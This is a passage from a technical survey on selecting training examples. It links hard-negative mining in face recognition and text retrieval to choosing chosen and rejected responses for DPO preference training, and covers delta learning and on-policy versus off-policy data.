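Researchers in face recognition and text search faced the same problem years before preference training existed. Their models also learn by comparing a right example with a wrong one, and as a model improves, most wrong examples become too easy to teach it anything. The usual remedy is to look for hard negatives, wrong examples that are difficult for the model to distinguish from the right one. Several rules for choosing preference pairs draw on this work, but some of its assumptions fail when a language model writes both examples itself.

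### The triplet loss

Contrastive learning trains a model to turn each input, such as a photo, into a list of numbers called an embedding, which acts as a point in space. Matching inputs should end up close together and non-matching inputs far apart. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, applied this to faces. Each of their training examples is a triplet: a photo of one person (the anchor, $a$), another photo of the same person (the positive, $p$) and a photo of someone else (the negative, $n$). The triplet loss is

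$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; D_{ap}^2 - D_{an}^2 + \alpha\big),$$

where $D_{ap}$ is the distance from anchor to positive, $D_{an}$ is the distance from anchor to negative, and $\alpha$ is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the negative's squared distance exceeds the positive's by at least the margin.

All embeddings have length one, so squared distances run from 0 to 4. Suppose the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor.

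| Type of negative | Squared distance from anchor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.4 | 0 |
| Semi-hard | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An easy triplet has no gradient, so it uses computation without changing the model. Random negatives nearly always produce easy triplets. Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, point out that when points are spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, almost every pair is about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, a squared distance of 2. With a margin of 0.2, a negative at that distance produces a loss only if the positive's squared distance is above 1.8, meaning two photos of the same person are almost as far apart as photos of strangers.

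Schroff and colleagues found that selecting the hardest negatives could cause a different failure, in which the model collapsed early in training and gave every photo the same embedding. This can happen because collapsing reduces the loss when training uses only hard triplets. A hard triplet has a loss above 0.2, because its negative is closer to the anchor than its positive is. In a collapsed model all distances are zero, so the formula gives every triplet a loss of exactly 0.2.

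Wu and colleagues add that the force pushing a negative away is proportional to its distance, so it almost disappears for a very close negative, while the pull on a distant positive stays strong. They also note that when two points nearly coincide, small random errors in their positions determine the direction of the push. The hardest negatives in a whole dataset also tend to be mislabelled or badly photographed faces, which makes the problem worse.

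*FaceNet* solved this by using semi-hard negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. Their loss is between 0 and 0.2, so a collapse would raise it to 0.2. The team picked them from batches of about 1,800 photos using the current embeddings, so the negatives became harder as the model improved. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) describes a production system that also relied on semi-hard negatives.

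But fewer negatives fall in the semi-hard band as training succeeds. Wu and colleagues argue that eventually none are left and the model stops improving. They cite *FaceNet* itself, where the loss fell much more slowly after the early stages and the final system took 80 days to train.

### Sampling across the range of difficulty

Wu and colleagues instead proposed distance-weighted sampling, which draws negatives about equally from all distances. It selects each negative with a probability inversely proportional to how common its distance is, up to a cap that limits the number of very close, noisy ones. They tested it on photos of products sold online. The table shows how often the top search result was another photo of the same product.

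| Loss | Random | Semi-hard | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (fixed distance threshold) | 30.1% | 49.4% | 39.2% |
| Triplet, squared distance | – | 49.7% | 53.4% |
| Triplet, plain distance | – | 47.4% | 54.5% |
| Margin-based (Wu and colleagues' own) | 37.5% | 61.0% | 61.7% |

Most of the gain came from no longer choosing negatives at random. The choice between the two better rules mattered less and depended on the loss. Distance weighting beat the other rule by seven points with one triplet loss but by only 0.7 with the margin-based loss. It did worse than the other rule with the contrastive loss, for which Wu and colleagues could not find good settings.

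Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, made difficulty adjustable. They worked with unlabelled images, where the positive is an altered copy of the anchor, for example cropped or recoloured, and the negatives are other images from the dataset. Their method favours a negative $x^-$ in proportion to

$$e^{h\,s(x,x^-)},$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the two embeddings and $h$ sets the hardness. At $h=0$ the negatives are random. At $h=1$, a negative whose similarity is higher by 2 counts about seven times as much. On the image dataset STL10 this raised classification accuracy by 7.3 points over the standard method, and the model needed only 60 passes over the data to match what the standard method reached in 400. On CIFAR10, an easier dataset, the gain was slight and disappeared when each anchor had many negatives.

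Raising $h$ further eventually reduced accuracy. To find out why, Robinson and colleagues used the images' true classes to choose the positives, which also let the method correct accurately for negatives that belonged to the anchor's class. Accuracy then rose steadily with hardness until it levelled off. So in this setting, hard negatives reduced accuracy mainly because some of them belonged to the same class as the anchor.

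### False negatives

A false negative is an example used as a non-match in training even though it matches as well as the positive does. In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) studied how random sampling produces false negatives. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, about one in ten random negatives shares the anchor's class, so an anchor with 510 negatives has about 51 false ones.

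Their correction needs no labels for the negatives. A random sample is a mixture of same-class and other-class images, so the average over the true negatives follows by subtraction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true negatives}}[e^{s}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[e^{s}] - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positives}}[e^{s}]}{1-\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the share of data in the anchor's class. If the average is 3 over all images and 12 over positives, and $\tau$ is 0.1, the true negatives average (3 − 1.2)/0.9 = 2. Chuang and colleagues put this value into the loss in place of the raw average and improved accuracy on STL10 by 4.26%. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where false negatives are rarer, accuracy rose only from 73.6% to 74.6%.

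This corrects the average without identifying individual false negatives, so it is less useful for hard negatives, where the examples closest to the anchor are the most likely to match it. The problem is extreme in MS MARCO, a large dataset of search questions whose annotators marked only a few relevant passages per question. *RocketQA* (2020) manually checked top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant. Using such passages as negatives made the search model worse, but hard negatives improved it after a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads question and passage together, filtered out the likely false negatives.

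Later systems mostly search for the hardest negatives and then remove suspected false negatives. One widely used filter compares each negative's score with the positive's. *NV-Embed* (2024) describes the version from NV-Retriever, a method by Moreira and colleagues. A separate "teacher" model scores every passage, and the developers discard any negative that scores more than 95% of the positive's score. If the positive scores 0.80, the cut-off is 0.76. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models for searching document images, uses the same threshold. The filter depends on the teacher's accuracy, since it keeps false negatives that the teacher scores too low and discards true negatives that the teacher scores too high.

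Language models can now check the labels themselves. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) describes a cascade of language models that finds false negatives and relabels them as positives, which improved search results on the BEIR and AIR-Bench benchmarks. *ARHN* (2026) does the relabelling with open-source models. The advantage of relabelling over a threshold is that it turns a false negative into an extra positive instead of discarding it.

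### What carries over to preference pairs

The usual contrastive loss compares one positive, with similarity $s^+$ to the anchor, with many negatives:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_i e^{s_i^-}}.$$

With a single negative, this equals $-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)$, which has the same form as the DPO loss. The prompt corresponds to the anchor, the chosen response to the positive, the rejected response to the negative, and the implicit margin to the difference in similarity. Both losses therefore weight pairs the same way.

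False negatives are a problem for preference pairs too, because a mislabelled pair like the Zulu one can get a high weight. Selecting the pairs that are hardest for the policy makes mislabelled pairs more common in the training data, as happened with false negatives in MS MARCO.

*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) reports that negatives from the same training batch gave small gradients, and that negatives from the entire collection gave much larger ones. The method keeps updating its search index during training, because passages that were hard for an earlier model may no longer be hard for the current one. The need to refresh negatives carries over to preference training, where Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of offline and online DPO shows a similar benefit from fresh responses.

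In *AGENTICREC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) refresh the negatives used to train a product recommendation system. They collect the items that the current model wrongly ranked above the one a customer bought, then pick one at random. They pick at random because always taking the top-ranked item could make pairs ambiguous, which is similar to the reasoning behind semi-hard sampling. Their system is trained with reinforcement learning, so it is not direct evidence about DPO.

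### When easy negatives drown out the useful ones

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, tested the effect of easy negatives on DPO itself. Their language models predict the next item a user will choose, such as a musician or a video game. The item the user chose is the chosen response, and other items are the rejected responses. Since negatives are plentiful, several DPO variants compare each chosen item with many rejected ones at once.

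Adding more negatives improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, even though the training loss kept falling. One variant, DMPO, picked the right item from 21 candidates in 62.2% of cases with one negative, 63.3% with three and 58.5% with 15. During training, the share of negatives that the model ranked at least as high as the chosen item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, when it should have fallen. Hu and colleagues attribute this to easy negatives, which make up the large majority and dominate the average gradient.

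The DMPO formula suggests a second cause. It averages the implicit margins of all the negatives before applying the sigmoid, so every negative in the group gets the same weight. Suppose 14 negatives have a margin of 6 and one has a margin of −1. The average is 5.5, which gives the group a weight of 0.004. The hard negative would have a weight of 0.73 in its own pair.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, DynamicPO, first looks for negatives that are more probable under the model than the chosen item. If there are none, it sorts the negatives into three clusters by probability and keeps the most probable cluster. On average it keeps 3.4 out of 15 negatives. It also adjusts $\beta$ for each negative. The table shows results for three losses on LastFM, a music dataset.

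| Loss | Best result without selection | 19 negatives, no selection | 19 negatives, DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 63.3% (3 negatives) | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| MPPO | 69.2% (5 negatives) | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| S-DPO | 67.5% (19 negatives) | 67.5% | 68.4% |

S-DPO showed no decline, and Hu and colleagues suggest that it already gives less weight to negatives that the model separates well. This fits the idea that the averaging causes much of the decline. In ordinary DPO, with one rejected response per pair, an easy pair wastes computation but doesn't lower the weight of a hard one. The finding therefore matters most to developers who want to use many rejected responses per prompt in a single loss.

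LastFM has only 1,220 listening histories, a tenth of them for testing, so a difference of one point is about one user. The gain for DMPO is too large to dismiss for that reason, and also appeared on larger datasets of books (from 53.5% to 67.3%) and games (from 63.8% to 69.9%). A simpler rule, which always keeps the three most probable negatives, reached 64.9% on LastFM, compared with 66.6% for DynamicPO and 58.5% for DMPO with all 15 negatives. Hu and colleagues leave dialogue and instruction following to future work.

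### Where the analogy breaks down

When a search model improves, its developers can find harder negatives by searching more of a fixed collection of passages written by other people. A policy trained on its own responses has no such collection, and as it improves, it stops writing the bad responses that earlier rounds used as negatives.

Those responses are also fairly hard from the start, because the policy only samples text to which it assigns reasonably high probability. The equivalent of a random negative would be a response to a different prompt. Most of the gain in Wu and colleagues' results came from moving away from random negatives, which on-policy sampling already avoids. Further mining may therefore help less than the retrieval results suggest.

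Face recognition also differs from preference training in that two photos either show the same person or don't, while response quality varies by degree. A photo of a different person is a true negative however close the resemblance, so a hard negative can have a reliable label. That is why accuracy kept rising with hardness once Robinson and colleagues used true classes. For preference pairs, "hard" can mean a small distance between the responses or a small difference in their quality. Responses as close as `max(xs)` and `max(0, max(xs))` can still be labeled reliably, but filtering cannot turn two equally good responses into a useful comparison.

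Finally, the triplet loss moves points on a unit sphere, while DPO changes the probability of text. The squared distance between two points on the sphere can't exceed 4, and a triplet stops affecting training once it meets the margin. In DPO, the log-probability of a rejected response has no lower limit, and the pair's weight never quite reaches zero.

The DPO loss also doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. In the earlier example with a margin of 2, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 5 and the rejected one's fell by 15. If both had fallen, by 10 and 30 respectively, the margin and the loss would be the same, but the policy would have become less likely to write either response. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training. Pairs of similar responses may be especially prone to it, because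 an update that lowers the probability of one response can also lower the probability of phrasing it shares with the other.

A false negative can do more lasting damage in preference training than in retrieval. Training makes the policy less likely to write a wrongly rejected response again, so the next round has fewer chances to correct the mistake. In retrieval, the passage stays in the search collection, and a later check can correct its label.

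### Choosing the closest option that is reliably worse

One recent rule treats the two kinds of hardness separately. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to recommend changes to a web page so that AI search engines will cite it more. There are 15 possible changes, such as adding quotations or statistics, and the team tests up to 50 combinations per page. An AI search engine answers the query five times for each combination, which gives a mean score $\mu$ and a standard error $SE$.

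The combination with the highest mean becomes the chosen response, provided that it beats the unchanged page in a significance test. A combination $i$ can become the rejected response only if

$$t_i = \frac{\mu_{\text{chosen}}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{SE_{\text{chosen}}^2+SE_i^2}} > 1.86,$$

which corresponds to a 5% chance of passing if the two were equally good. Among those that qualify, the rule takes the one that shares the most settings with the chosen combination, and it breaks ties by the smallest $t$.

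Suppose the chosen combination has a mean of 30 and all standard errors are 1, so a rejected one must score below about 27.4. Three candidates differ from the chosen combination in one, two and seven settings, and they score 29, 26 and 15 respectively. The rule selects the second. The first is closest but might be just as good as the chosen combination. The third is clearly worse, but it differs in so many settings that the pair doesn't show which change mattered.

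The 5% figure is somewhat optimistic because the chosen combination has the highest of up to 50 noisy averages, so part of its lead is probably luck. Some rejected combinations will be nearly as good. To use the rule on written responses, a developer would need a judge whose scores vary between repeated readings. Even then, the test can't detect a bias that affects every reading.

The results give only limited support for the rule. When the responses were bare lists of changes, DPO on these pairs scored 23.9, slightly below the 24.1 from supervised fine-tuning alone. Sourirajan and colleagues think the lists were too alike to give a useful signal. When each list came with a written explanation based on the test scores, DPO raised the result from 29.3 to 32.6. The explanations also made the text of the two responses differ far more, so we can't attribute the gain to picking the closest combination.

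An experiment with charts suggests that the two items in a pair can be too similar even when the label is right. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to alter the code behind 10,000 charts so that the correct answer to a question changed while the chart looked much the same. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, to prefer the answer that fits the chart it is given. The table shows the model's score on CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers.

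| Training pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4 |
| All 10,000 | 67.1 |
| The half with the least similar charts | 69.3 |
| The half with the most similar charts | 61.8 |

The model learned almost nothing from the most similar half of the pairs. Bao and colleagues describe these pairs as noise, but their labels should be correct by construction. The model may have learned so little because the team froze the part that processes images, so it could not learn to detect differences that this part missed. The result also applies only loosely to pairs of written responses, because the similarity is between charts rather than between the two answers.

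When the charts also differed in irrelevant ways (their colours and unrelated data points), the score with all 10,000 pairs fell from 67.1 to 64.6.

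## Generating the candidate responses

Developers can only select preference pairs from the responses that models have written. Much of what a model can learn in a round therefore depends on which prompts developers use, how many responses they sample, at what temperature, and which model writes each response in a pair.

### Prompts that are too hard

In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) ranked the roughly 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback by the average reward of ten responses from the policy, counting prompts with low averages as hard. They then trained models with DPO on either the hardest quarter or the same number of easier prompts, pairing the best and worst of five responses for each prompt. One of the models was Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been through supervised fine-tuning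 but no preference training. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The models learned something from hard prompts alone, but including those prompts in a larger set didn't help. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the hardest quarter from the full set, the Tülu and Mistral models both improved slightly. The stronger Llama model learned about equally well from hard and easy prompts, so difficulty depends on the policy. A prompt that is too hard in the first round may be useful by the third, which is a reason to rerank the prompts each round. An old ranking is still better than none, because models partly agree on which prompts are hard.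 Tülu and Llama shared more than 9,000 of their roughly 15,000 hardest prompts, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

The team tried three remedies on the Tülu model: ordering the prompts from easy to hard, finding better chosen responses for the hard ones, and removing the hard ones.

| Training data | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| All prompts in random order | 34.4% |
| All prompts, from easy to hard | 33.8% |
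| Best of 20 responses as chosen, for the hardest 20% / 40% of prompts | 33.6% / 33.2% |
| Chosen response from Llama 3 70B, for the hardest 20% / 40% | 34.4% / 26.1% |
| A random 30% of prompts removed | 33.5% |
| The hardest 30% removed | 36.9% |

Only removal helped. For Mistral, removing the hardest half raised the win rate from 29.2% to 31.0%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the 30% share for Tülu was the best of several that the team tried on AlpacaEval 2 itself. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, removal added only 0.6 points for Tülu and 0.5 for Mistral.

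Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model's capacity is the limit, since improving the chosen responses did not help. But average reward may not measure difficulty alone. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so a reward model can give lower scores to every response to one type of prompt without changing how it ranks any pair. A second reward model gave similar difficulty rankings, so they are less likely to come from a quirk of one model, but both models could share the same quirk.

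The topic of a prompt is also a poor guide to what its pairs will teach. *Olmo 3* found that adding more coding prompts to the preference data lowered the model's coding scores, and concluded that the mix of topics does not reliably match how the responses in a pair differ.

### Sample size and temperature

Xiao and colleagues chose ten samples per prompt for measuring difficulty because the distribution of average rewards looked almost the same with 20. They also cited a p-value of less than 0.05 from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. Such a p-value is evidence that the distributions differ, although with 61,000 prompts even a trivial difference would produce one. Sampling error gives a better argument, since the error in an average of ten rewards is about a third of the spread among single responses, and with 20 it is still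 more than a fifth. Ten samples are enough to sort prompts into quarters by difficulty but not to rank prompts of similar difficulty.

Five samples per prompt are often enough to build a pair, though a larger pool can help if the pairing rule uses it well.

At a sampling temperature of $T$, the model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.2 changes them to 99.9% and 0.1%, a temperature of 0.7 to 88% and 12%, and a temperature of 2 to 67% and 33%. Near zero, the model writes the same response every time, so it needs a fairly high temperature if it writes both responses in a pair. Xiao and colleagues used 0.8. When two different models write the responses, the temperature can be low because the models already respond differently.

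A higher temperature widens the reward gap partly by making the worst responses worse. Developers can check for this by recording the best score for each prompt as well as the gap. If the gap grows only because the lowest scores fall, most of the extra pairs trivially contrast a normal response with a broken one.

### Four ways to divide the writing

| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Source of the contrast | Main weakness |
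|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Current policy | The judge's ranking | The candidates grow alike as the policy improves |
| Current policy | Older or weaker model | The difference between the models | Style may reveal which model wrote which response |
| Stronger model or a person | Current policy | The chosen writer's greater skill | Training can turn into imitation |
| Weak model | Even weaker model | The difference between the models | The difference may not concern quality |

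In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, using rejected responses from the initial model restored much of the lost contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Whether the rejected responses are the right ones to change depends on how much each kind of response contributes to DPO.

### The case for better chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Their theory starts from the distributions of the two sides. Suppose that the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data will contain $a$ chosen over $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ and the reverse with frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's predicted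 odds match the ratio of these frequencies, so the implicit margin between $a$ and $b$ should be

$$\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

The policy that satisfies this for every pair is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This result does not require the Bradley-Terry formula to hold. If the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the ratio is one and the policy learns nothing. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy is exactly $\pi_w$, which imitates the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. The rejected responses may matter less, because two sets of them can give nearly the same policy even if they differ widely in how often they include responses that are very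 rare under $\pi_w$.

They also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response cannot appear in the data. They assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real model, the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses, so training on one response can make a similar one more likely.

A further theorem covers the case where a person or a stronger model supplies fixed chosen responses and the current policy supplies the rejected ones. While margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the average push is $\beta/2$ times the average gradient for the chosen side minus the average gradient for the rejected side. If the rejected responses are random samples from the policy, the second average is zero:

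$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y|x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

When rejected responses are sampled at random, their effect averages out, and DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, and plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. If a judge instead picks the worst of several on-policy responses as the rejected one, the effect no longer averages out, and training pushes the policy away from its own mistakes.

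In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt into quality tiers. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, which started at 12.7%, on different combinations of tiers from UltraFeedback.

| Quality of the side that varies | Chosen varies, rejected is always the worst | Rejected varies, chosen is always the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
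| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

Improving the chosen response raised scores by as much as 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one raised them by at most 2.9. Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend from varying the rejected response. But on this dataset, scores on AlpacaEval 2, the knowledge test MMLU and the instruction-following test IFEval all rose with every step down in rejected quality. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the worst rejected responses again gave the best AlpacaEval 2 result, but the other three tiers scored about the same as each other.

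A better chosen response also widens the reward gap, so the team tested the two effects separately. With the average gap held at about 3.5 reward points, raising the average chosen score by 2.2 points increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap had a smaller effect. The win rate rose from 31.6% to 33.0% when the gap widened from 1.9 to 3.5, and from 28.4% to 29.2% when the gap widened from 1.3 to 4.5.

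This is good evidence that a wide gap has little value in itself. It provides little evidence about near-ties, because the smallest average gap in the experiment was 1.3. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the label is correct 79% of the time at a gap of that size.

### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model can improve by training on pairs of responses from two models that are no better than itself. They call the difference in quality between the two responses the delta. In their simplest experiment, they counted bold section headings in responses from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which initially averaged 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1. Reversing the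 pairs lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged from the initial 5.9.

In a realistic test, the team trained Tülu 3 8B SFT to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The larger model's response was always the chosen one, and no judge checked the pairs.

| Model or training data | Average over 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
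|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, writer of the chosen responses | 57.5 | 17.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT before training | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| After DPO on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| After DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The original data came from much larger models, and GPT-4o had labelled it for about $10,000. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time.

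The trained model doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score of the model that wrote its chosen responses, so the quality of those responses did not limit its own. Pan and colleagues' formula shows why. Suppose that the policy answers 70% of questions correctly, the chosen writer 60% and the rejected writer 40%, and that the responses differ in no other way. The ratio of the chosen writer's probability to the rejected writer's, $\pi_w/\pi_l$, is 1.5 for correct answers and 0.67 for wrong ones. At $\beta=1$, DPO therefore multiplies the policy's odds of a correct answer by 2.25, which raises its accuracy to 84%. Pan and colleagues note that $\beta$ is usually between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1 the factor would be 2.25 to the tenth power, about 3,300, though training stops long before the policy gets there. DPO imitates the chosen writer only in the special case where $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model writes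 the rejected responses.

The chosen response still has to be moderately good, and sufficiently better than the rejected one, for training to get the full benefit. Geng and colleagues trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in score grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Using a better model to write the chosen responses helped until that model was roughly as good as the policy, and helped much less after that. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse, even though the chosen responses were the best available. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell in those runs, so Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour that both shared.

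The current policy can also write the chosen responses. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it on its own responses lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it didn't require better responses from another model.

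Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the chosen writer and the rejected writer align with the perfect classifier, where 1 is a perfect match. Training helps, with high probability, if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N,$$

where $N$ is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the two writers' errors. In high dimensions the overlap is usually small, so most pairs of writers help. But the left side shrinks faster than the right as the student improves. For the same alignment between errors, the ratio of signal to noise falls by a factor of about 3.4 when the student's accuracy rises from 86% to 95.5%. A pair of writers that works in an early round may therefore stop working later.

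### Delta learning in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* describes two uses of delta learning. For the version of the model that reasons at length before answering, the team took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The 7B model averaged 70.3 before this stage. Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The chosen responses came from a stronger model, since Qwen3 32B scored 83.2, but the result shows that the rejected responses can determine whether training helps or harms. If the rejected responses were instead random responses from the policy, Pan and colleagues' theorem predicts that DPO would be close to the fine-tuning that lowered the average.

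For the version that answers directly, delta learning also helped to repair the judged data whose responses had all been too good.

| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer response models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring response as rejected | 57.4 |
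| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 |

The combination performed best, but about two thirds of its lead over the Qwen pairs alone came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The Qwen pairs alone also lowered the IFEval score from 83.2 to 78.6, and adding the judged pairs brought it back to 83.0.

### Where delta learning fails

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, could not reproduce the large gains. They kept the prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset and replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. Training OLMo 2 1B on the original data, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised its average score by 4.80 points. Training it on the datasets built from just two models lowered the score by 0.14 points on average. They attribute the difference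 to cues that reveal which model wrote a response.

They then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5 4B, but fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral 7B. The biggest improvements were on IFEval, which was also one of three benchmarks the team had used to rank the nine models. Drawing responses from more models seems to help, but much less than doing so with a judge.

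Training length may explain part of the conflict with the earlier results. Curci and colleagues always trained for 1,000 steps, or 128,000 pairs. The Olmo team found that some scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then declined, so it tuned the number of pairs.

Size can also be a bad proxy for quality. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on pairs from two search models of the same family, with 7B and 3B parameters, lowered its F1 score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. On reasoning tasks, where responses could be checked against the correct answer, the larger model's response was better only about two thirds of the time.

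The results on reasoning are more favourable. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems. They found that unchecked pairs, with chosen responses from a 7B model and rejected ones from a 3B model, worked about as well as pairs with verified answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the 7B model with stronger ones, up to 49B, barely changed the mathematics scores but steadily improved science and coding. Since the rejected responses still came from the same model, the quality of the chosen responses and the gap between chosen and rejected rose together, so the experiment fits both Pan and colleagues' account and Geng and colleagues'.

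These results support improving the chosen responses while the policy can still learn by imitating them. After that, the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses matters more, and having a weaker model write the rejected response is an easy way to create it. Using several weaker models is safer than using one, and a judge should still check that the chosen response is the better one.

### When on-policy responses are not the best source

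If the policy is weak, its own responses may include nothing worth reinforcing. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds of DPO with every order of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and the same judge labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round 1, then round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B SFT | Phi-2 |
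|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which had already had extensive training, did best when trained on its own responses throughout. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, did best when trained on other models' responses first and then on its own. Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into an early stage, when the policy needs varied responses, and a later stage, when it needs high-quality ones. The early stage fits Kim and colleagues' coverage theory. The Phi-2 results add little, because differences of one or two points are close to the noise on a benchmark of 805 prompts.

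Which source works better also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy data on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the same algorithm for both. On-policy data did better by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, while off-policy data did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. A likely reason is that open-ended prompts have many good answers, and the policy samples only a few kinds of them.

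Even a small share of on-policy text can help. Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy rejected responses into existing data at a rate of 10%. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. A rate of 20% gave no further gain.

### Why the candidates grow alike

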